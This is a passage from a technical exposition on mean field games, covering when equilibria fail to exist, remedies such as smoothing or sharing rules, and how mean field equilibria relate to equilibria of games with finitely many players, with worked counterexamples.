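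But their main counterexample has no equilibrium of any of these kinds. It is Voorneveld's minority game with a distribution in place of countably many players: action $a$ pays 1 if the share $m$ choosing it is below $1/2$, and otherwise action $b$ does. Under any scheme, a player who obeys earns $\mathbb{E}\min(m,1-m)$ on average. Always playing $a$ earns $P(m<1/2)$, and always playing $b$ earns $P(m \ge 1/2)$. In a coarse correlated equilibrium neither can exceed what obeying earns, and adding the two inequalities gives

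$$1 \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\min(m,1-m).$$

This is possible only if $m = 1/2$ with probability one. But then $b$ always wins and obeying earns only $1/2$, a contradiction. A similar calculation rules out coarse correlated equilibria in the crowding game.

Muller and colleagues point out that finite games always have correlated equilibria, even when payoffs jump, so the failure comes from the infinite population.

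### What a modeller can do

One option is to smooth the payoff by replacing the jump in the crowding game with a straight line from $+1$ at $s = 1/2 - \delta$ to $-1$ at $s = 1/2 + \delta$. State 1 then pays 0 at $s = 1/2$, and there is an equilibrium in which everyone chooses it with probability $1/2$. However small $\delta$ is, this is far from an equilibrium of the original game, where state 1 pays $-1$ at $s = 1/2$. Smoothing is easiest to defend if it describes something real, such as an authority that measures the share with a random error common to all players.

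Private noise does not smooth this jump, because it averages out across the population. If players reach their chosen state with probability 0.9, the one-period map takes the values 0.9 and 0.1 and still has no fixed point. For the same reason, rewarding randomisation with an entropy term does not restore existence here, although it did with finitely many actions.

**Accepting approximate equilibria** does not help in the crowding game if all players use the same strategy without a coordinator. If the share in state 1 is $s < 1/2$, a player gains $1-s$ per period by always choosing 1. If $s \ge 1/2$, she gains $s$ per period by always choosing 0. The gain is always at least $1/2$.

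Muller and colleagues prove that, with a coordinator, finite models have approximate correlated equilibria for every $\varepsilon > 0$. Their proof uses learning algorithms that converge to these equilibria. In their counterexample, the coordinator can flip a coin to choose between $m = 0.51$ and $m = 0.49$. A player who obeys wins 49% of the time, and one who does the opposite wins 51%. The scheme needs someone to run it and keep the draw secret, and players willing to give up a small gain by obeying.

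**One remedy is to redefine the payoff at the jump.** Let state 1 pay any amount between $-1$ and $+1$ when $s = 1/2$, and let the equilibrium determine the amount. The one-period map then has a closed graph and convex values, so Kakutani's theorem applies, and the solution is $s = 1/2$ with a payoff of 0. This makes sense if something outside the model can divide the gains and losses at the threshold, but not if a law fixes the payoff there at $-1$. Khan and colleagues discuss such "sharing rules" for games with finitely many players and warn that the resulting equilibria can involve strictly dominated strategies. Their own finitely additive strategies do not change the payoffs, but, as we saw, the population's behaviour then need not match the players' choices.

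## From the infinite population to finitely many players, and back

An existence theorem concerns a population so large that its distribution isn't random and no player can shift it. With $N$ players, private shocks do not average out completely and each player moves the distribution a little, so a player may be able to gain by departing from the equilibrium strategy.

Let $J_i(\sigma,\pi)$ be the expected payoff of player $i$ when she uses $\sigma$ and everyone else uses $\pi$. The strategy $\pi$ is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if

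$$J_i(\sigma,\pi) \le J_i(\pi,\pi) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every admissible } \sigma.$$

A theorem of this kind has to specify which strategies $\sigma$ are admissible. A local strategy depends only on the date and the player's own state, while other strategies may depend on the states of all players. It also matters whether the bound holds from every starting state or only on average over starting states.

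### The size of the error in an example

In the capacity model with price $13-m$, let $m$ be the average capacity of a firm's $N-1$ rivals. Suppose all firms invest 4, as in the mean field equilibrium, and the rivals' initial capacities are independent draws from the uniform distribution on $[8,12]$. Then the gap $e = m - 10$ has mean zero and variance $\tfrac{4}{3(N-1)}$ at every date, and given its current value $e$, its expected value one period later is $e/2$.

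A firm that always invests 4 earns $5x+60$ on average, exactly as in the infinite population. A firm that watches its rivals can do better. A unit of capacity is worth $5 - 1.25e$ to it, so it invests $4 - e/2$, which raises its payoff by $e^2/8$ each period. The expected discounted gain is

$$\frac{1}{0.2}\cdot\frac18\cdot\frac{4}{3(N-1)} = \frac{5}{6(N-1)}.$$

This is 0.083 with 10 rivals and 0.0083 with 100, while a firm with capacity 10 earns 110 in total.

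### Two theorems in discrete time

Adlakha and colleagues prove that the gain from deviating vanishes as $N$ grows for the stationary equilibria of their model on the integers. It vanishes even if the deviating player tracks everyone's state, provided that the other players start from independent draws from the equilibrium distribution. The proof requires the equilibrium distribution to have light tails. In the quality ladder, revenue depends on the average of $(y+1)^\theta$ over rivals. If this average were infinite in the limit, revenue would be zero there but positive in every finite market. Every equilibrium that their existence theorem provides has light tails, so the approximation theorem covers it.

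Saldi and colleagues prove a similar theorem for equilibria along a path on unbounded continuous state spaces, where players can deviate to strategies that depend on the date and their own state. But they also assume that the equilibrium strategy is continuous in the state, which their existence theorem does not guarantee. The fixed point in that theorem is a sequence of joint distributions over states and actions, and splitting each one into a distribution over states and a strategy guarantees only that the strategy is measurable.

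A game with three dates shows what can go wrong. At date 0 each player is at $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. At date 1 everyone moves to the average position of all players. Each player then chooses $1$ or $-1$ as their position at date 2. A player at $x$ at that date receives a reward of $-x$ times the average position.

In the infinite population, everyone is at 0 at date 1. If everyone then flips a coin to choose between $-1$ and $1$, the final average is 0 and both choices give a payoff of 0. Consider the strategy that flips a coin at 0 and goes to $1$ from every other position. It is optimal at every position and generates the equilibrium path. But if $N$ is odd, the average at date 1 is never exactly 0, so all players go to $1$ and get a payoff of $-1$. A player who goes to $-1$ instead gets $(N-2)/N$, so she gains $2 - 2/N$, which tends to 2 as $N$ grows. The strategy that flips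 a coin at every position is continuous and avoids this problem.

We can check continuity in several cases:

- On the integers, or any other set of isolated states, every strategy is continuous.
- If the best action against the equilibrium path is unique in every state, it varies continuously with the state, by the argument for compact state spaces. The concavity conditions given there guarantee uniqueness.
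- The same argument covers the best randomised choice when the payoff includes an entropy term.

### Bounds for every player at once

Huang, Malhamé and Caines showed for continuous-time games that the gain from deviating is of order $1/\sqrt N$. Most later theorems also bound the gain on average, so a few players with unusual starting states might still gain a lot. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026) bounds the largest gain among all players who start within distance $N^\delta$ of the origin, both for one-period games and for continuous-time games with constant noise and bounded drift.

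The bound tends to zero if $\delta < 1/p$, where $p$ is the order of the Wasserstein distance in which the model is Lipschitz in the population. The restriction is natural. With $p = 1$, players may react to the average state, and a player who starts at distance $N$ shifts that average by about 1. Few players start so far out, however. If starting states are independent and have a finite moment of order $q > p$, the probability that any player starts outside the ball is at most

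$$N\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}|X_0|^q}{N^{\delta q}},$$

which tends to zero if we choose $\delta$ between $1/q$ and $1/p$.

Djete and Touzi need only a measurable equilibrium strategy. In the one-period game, actions depend on starting states, which are the same in the finite and the infinite population. In continuous time, each player acts on the state she would have in the infinite population, which she can compute from her own starting state and noise. In the three-date game, this state is 0 at date 1, so everyone would flip a coin.

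Their one-period theorem also drops the assumption that starting states are independent, and requires only that the distribution of starting states and actions across the $N$ players converges to its equilibrium counterpart. The theorem assumes that the transition is continuous in the population and the action, but with such starting states it must also be continuous in the starting state, as the example of a countable population with player $j$ at $1/j$ showed.

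### A contest in which the approximation fails

Continuity of the reward also matters for passing to finitely many players, even when a mean field equilibrium exists without it. *Mean Field Contest with Singularity* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) studies a contest in which each player observes a private Brownian motion with drift, started at $x_0 > 0$ and absorbed at 0, and chooses when to stop it. Her reward depends on the rank of her final position. If the drift is not too large, there is exactly one mean field equilibrium. Its strategy is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the $N$-player contest for large $N$ if the reward is a continuous function of the rank, but this fails if the reward has any jump.

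Suppose there is no drift, $x_0 = 1$, and the top half of the players win a prize of 1. A player's expected position stays at 1, so she can achieve any distribution of final positions with mean 1. In the mean field equilibrium, half of the players stop at 2 and half end at 0. A player has no reason to stop in between, because exactly half of the population would finish ahead of her and she would just miss the prize.

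Now let 101 players use this strategy, with prizes for the top 50. The number of a player's 100 opponents who reach 2 is random, and it is at most 49 with probability 0.46. In that case she wins if she stops just above 0. So she can wait until she is just above 0 or just above 2, each with probability close to $1/2$, and win with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 0.46 = 0.73$$

instead of $50/101 \approx 0.50$. Her gain tends to $1/4$ as $N$ grows.

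The exact equilibria of the finite contests nevertheless converge to the mean field equilibrium. With 101 players, Nutz and Zhang's formula implies that about 16% stop between 0.1 and 1.9. These players are necessary for the finite equilibrium because they make it unprofitable for others to stop there. Their share shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so it is zero in the limit.

Prizes that are optimal in the mean field model can be far from optimal for finitely many players. In the infinite population, rewarding the top half makes the median player stop as high as possible, at 2. With 101 players and the same prizes, the median equilibrium position is about 0.93. Nutz and Zhang find that, as $N$ grows, the mean field design achieves only half as much as the best design for $N$ players.

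### Proving existence through finite games

We can also construct a mean field equilibrium as a limit of equilibria of games with finitely many players. *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games* (Fischer, 2014) does this for diffusions over a finite horizon. The noise may depend on the state and the population, and it may vanish, but players do not control it.

1. For each $N$, take an $\varepsilon_N$-Nash equilibrium of the $N$-player game, with $\varepsilon_N \to 0$. Its existence needs a fixed-point theorem too, but for a game with finitely many players.
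2. Consider the joint distribution of state paths, relaxed controls and noise across the $N$ players. These random distributions are tight under a mild integrability condition, so a subsequence converges.
3. Every limit satisfies the consistency condition, because the controlled martingale problem carries over to the limit.
4. If the limiting population path is not random, the limit is also optimal. Otherwise some deviation would be profitable against it. If one player adopts this deviation in the $N$-player game, she hardly moves the population, so for large $N$ she gains more than $\varepsilon_N$, a contradiction.

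The path is not random if the players' strategies are independent and identically distributed. Exact equilibria with such strategies need not exist, but Fischer proves that approximate ones do if the action set is compact, the coefficients are bounded, and players may use only their own starting state and noise. The existence of a mean field equilibrium follows as a by-product.

### Limits with a random population

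Without the assumption in step 4, the limit may not be a mean field equilibrium, even if there are no aggregate shocks. Suppose $N$ is odd and each player first packs for the left, the right or both. Each then lands on a side at random, sees where everyone is, and chooses a side for the last date. Her payoff is the share of players on her side at the last date, multiplied by 3 if she packed only for that side, 2 if she packed for both, and 0 otherwise.

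It is an equilibrium for everyone to pack for both sides and then go to the side where more players landed. A player cannot predict the majority when she packs, so packing for one side would earn her 1.5 on average instead of 2. In the limit, exactly half of the players land on each side, yet they all end up on the same side, which is the left or the right with probability $1/2$ each. Against any deterministic population path, packing for the more popular side is better than packing for both. The limit is therefore neither a mean field equilibrium nor a random choice between mean field equilibria.

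As Fischer recounts, Lacker describes all such limits using weak equilibria, like those for games with aggregate shocks. The coin toss in this game comes from the fluctuations of the finite population, which disappear from the distribution in the limit but still affect how the players behave.

### Threats that work for every finite $N$

Doncel and colleagues give a game in which the limiting path is deterministic but is not a mean field equilibrium. Players are in state $C$ (cooperate) or $D$ (defect) and get opportunities to change state at rate 1. If $m_C$ and $m_D$ are the shares of players in the two states, the cost per unit of time is $m_C + 3m_D$ in state $C$ and $2m_D$ in state $D$. Since $m_C + m_D = 1$, the cost in $C$ is $1 + 2m_D$, which is always 1 more than the cost in $D$. A single player in a mean field game cannot influence $m_D$, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to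 choose $D$.

With $N$ players, consider the strategy of choosing $C$ as long as everyone is in $C$ and choosing $D$ otherwise. Let $\beta$ be the discount rate and let all players start in $C$.

- If everyone follows the strategy, each player pays 1 forever, which adds up to $1/\beta$.
- If one player switches to $D$, the others see that $m_C < 1$ and switch at their next opportunities. For large $N$ the share in $D$ is then about $1 - e^{-t}$ after time $t$, and the deviating player pays
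$$\int_0^\infty 2\,(1-e^{-t})\,e^{-\beta t}\,dt = \frac{2}{\beta(\beta+1)}.$$

Deviating costs more than cooperating if $\beta < 1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, cooperation costs 2, deviation costs 2.67, and the mean field equilibrium from the same start costs 3.33. Cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium for every large $N$, and neither its path nor its cost converges to the path or cost of the mean field equilibrium.

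The strategy is not optimal in one case off the equilibrium path. If a lone defector gets another opportunity before anyone has reacted, she stays in $D$ under the strategy, although she would do better to return to $C$, which restores cooperation. We can let her return without changing the conclusion, since she gets such an opportunity with probability about $1/N$.

In the infinite population the threat is empty, because nobody notices a single defector. She pays 0 forever while the others pay 1.

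Doncel and colleagues construct many more such equilibria in discrete time, where the folk theorem for repeated games applies. In one version, the cost per round is $-1$ for mutual defection, $-2$ for mutual cooperation, and $-3$ for defecting against cooperators. Players defect for $k$ rounds and then cooperate, with permanent defection as the punishment for deviating. If the discount factor $\delta$ is above $1/2$ and $N$ is large, this is an equilibrium with an average discounted cost of $-1-\delta^k$ for every $k$. None of these is an equilibrium of the mean field game, where a player who always defects has the lower cost $-1-2\delta^k$.

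A finite horizon rules out such threats in the prisoner's dilemma, because everyone defects at the end and, by backward induction, at every earlier time. Such threats can still work in other finite-horizon games. Doncel and colleagues add a third state $P$ (punish) such that "everyone in $D$" and "everyone in $P$" are both equilibria of the one-shot game, and everyone is worse off in the second. The threat of moving to $P$ then sustains cooperation during an initial phase, although nobody ever chooses $C$ in a mean field equilibrium.

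### Strategies for which the limits are equilibria

Players who use local strategies condition only on the date and their own state, so they cannot punish anyone. Doncel and colleagues prove that every sequence of $\varepsilon_N$-equilibria in local strategies, with $\varepsilon_N \to 0$, has a subsequence that converges to a mean field equilibrium. Conversely, every mean field equilibrium is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in local strategies for large $N$. Both results need only Lipschitz transition rates and continuous costs.

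*Strategies that are continuous in the population.* The threat strategy jumps when $m_C$ falls from 1 to $1 - 1/N$. *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence theorem that excludes such jumps. The players do not know the transition probabilities and maximise their payoff under the worst case in a given set. The population path depends on which case occurs, so a strategy must specify an action for each state and each population distribution.

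Liang and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists for every finite $N$. If these equilibria converge uniformly to a strategy that is continuous in the population, the limit is a mean field equilibrium. The strategies for different $N$ only need to be equicontinuous, because the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem then gives a convergent subsequence.

This is the only general route to existence that they offer, and it assumes that the finite equilibria are equicontinuous. That is a condition on the equilibria, which we do not know in advance, and not on payoffs or transitions. A direct fixed-point proof fails because the set of continuous strategies is not compact and a best response to a continuous strategy need not be continuous. They leave general existence open.

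They do solve one example explicitly. Players in state 1 choose an effort $u \in [0,1]$ and move to state 2 with a probability within $\epsilon$ of $u$. Players in state 2 stay there. All players receive $vu - u^2/2$, where $v$ is the share of players in state 2, so everyone chooses $u = v$. In the worst case the probability of moving is $\max(v-\epsilon, 0)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a share of 0.3 then grows to $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$ in one period, but a share of 0.08 never grows.

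*Short time steps and costly changes.* In *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games*, Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz (2025) allow strategies that depend on the whole population but make it costly to change state quickly. Players choose their transition probabilities, and the cost is strongly convex in the probability of moving divided by the length $h$ of a period. When $h$ is small, only a few players move in any period, so a player's best choice hardly depends on what the others are choosing at the same moment. For fixed $N$ and a fixed horizon, the symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium is therefore unique once $h$ is small enough, and threats cannot support a second one.

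Höfer and colleagues prove that if the horizon is also below a bound that does not depend on $N$, the mean field game has exactly one Markov perfect equilibrium, a single rule that gives an equilibrium path from every initial distribution. The finite-player equilibria and their values converge uniformly to this equilibrium and its value. The existence proof for the mean field game is direct and does not need the finite games.

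The bound on the horizon matters because, in continuous time, the equation that characterises such a rule can develop singularities after a finite time, even though the finite-player game has a unique equilibrium on every horizon. Under their assumptions, a mean field equilibrium still exists from each initial distribution for any horizon, but there may be no single smooth rule that connects these equilibria.
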